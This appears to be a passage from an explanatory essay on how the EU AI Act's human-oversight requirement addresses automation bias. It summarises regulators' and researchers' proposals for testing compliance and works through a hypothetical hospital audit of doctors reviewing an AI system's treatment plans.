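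The EDPS similarly wants public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says governments should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on reviewers to correct them. It also recommends regular outside audits of how people use a system. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret unless we know how often VioGén was right. The EDPS therefore calls for standard measures of how well reviewers detect and correct errors.

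### What the AI Act can demand about automation bias

The AI Act requires less than Green or the EDPS would like. Its clause on automation bias mentions only awareness, so a provider might try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning should not be enough. Because the article requires oversight to be effective, they interpret it as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely.

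They also think the duty extends to deployers, who must already support reviewers under Article 26. If heavy workloads make BetterTogether's doctors more likely to follow DocBot automatically, the hospital should arguably have to address those workloads.

Enforcing this would be difficult. A doctor who approves one wrong plan may have deferred to DocBot, or she may have considered the case carefully and still made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, and that repeating the situation as an experiment afterward would usually cost too much. Courts would probably have to rely on psychologists to examine the reviewer's instructions and records. Time stamps could make an experiment unnecessary in some cases, as with Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, which an expert could see were too short to be careful.

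The law could also lead reviewers to reject AI outputs too often. If providers fear penalties only for automation bias, they have a reason to design systems that encourage people to reject outputs. If doctors then spoiled good plans, the harm would fall on the hospital and its patients. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so the requirements can change as the evidence does.

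### Checklists, experiments and their cost

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, compares two ways to decide whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor with a checklist could ask whether reviewers have received training and know about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but BetterTogether could pass every item even if the doctors never caught a mistake.

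The other way is an experiment in which reviewers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and handle them correctly. The researchers could also compare several versions of the interface or the training. An experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that it takes a lot of time and expertise. Results from one hospital may not apply to another, and a software update or a change of staff could make them outdated. Small businesses might decide not to use AI because they could not afford to prove they were using it properly.

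They reply to this objection by combining the methods. An auditor would begin with a checklist and ask for an experiment if the answers left doubt. This would save money, but an auditor who is satisfied by training certificates may never ask for the experiment. It would be safer to require some evidence of performance wherever a mistake could do serious harm, even when the checklist answers leave no doubt.

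A small study can sometimes provide that evidence. When BetterTogether's doctors approve a plan, the patient receives exactly what DocBot proposed, so review can change the number of errors only when doctors override a plan. The hospital therefore needs to judge only the overrides to compare reviewed plans with DocBot alone. If DocBot is 90% accurate and the doctors catch half of its errors but replace 5% of its good plans with bad ones, they will override 95 of every 1,000 plans. An independent specialist could compare the two plans for each of these patients without knowing which one DocBot wrote. At ten minutes per patient, this would take about 16 hours.

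She would find that the doctors had corrected 50 plans and spoiled 45. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the hospital would need many more cases to learn whether review was slightly helpful or slightly harmful. But it would already know that its doctors were not removing most of DocBot's errors. It could try having them review only the uncertain plans before telling patients that a doctor's check made them safer.
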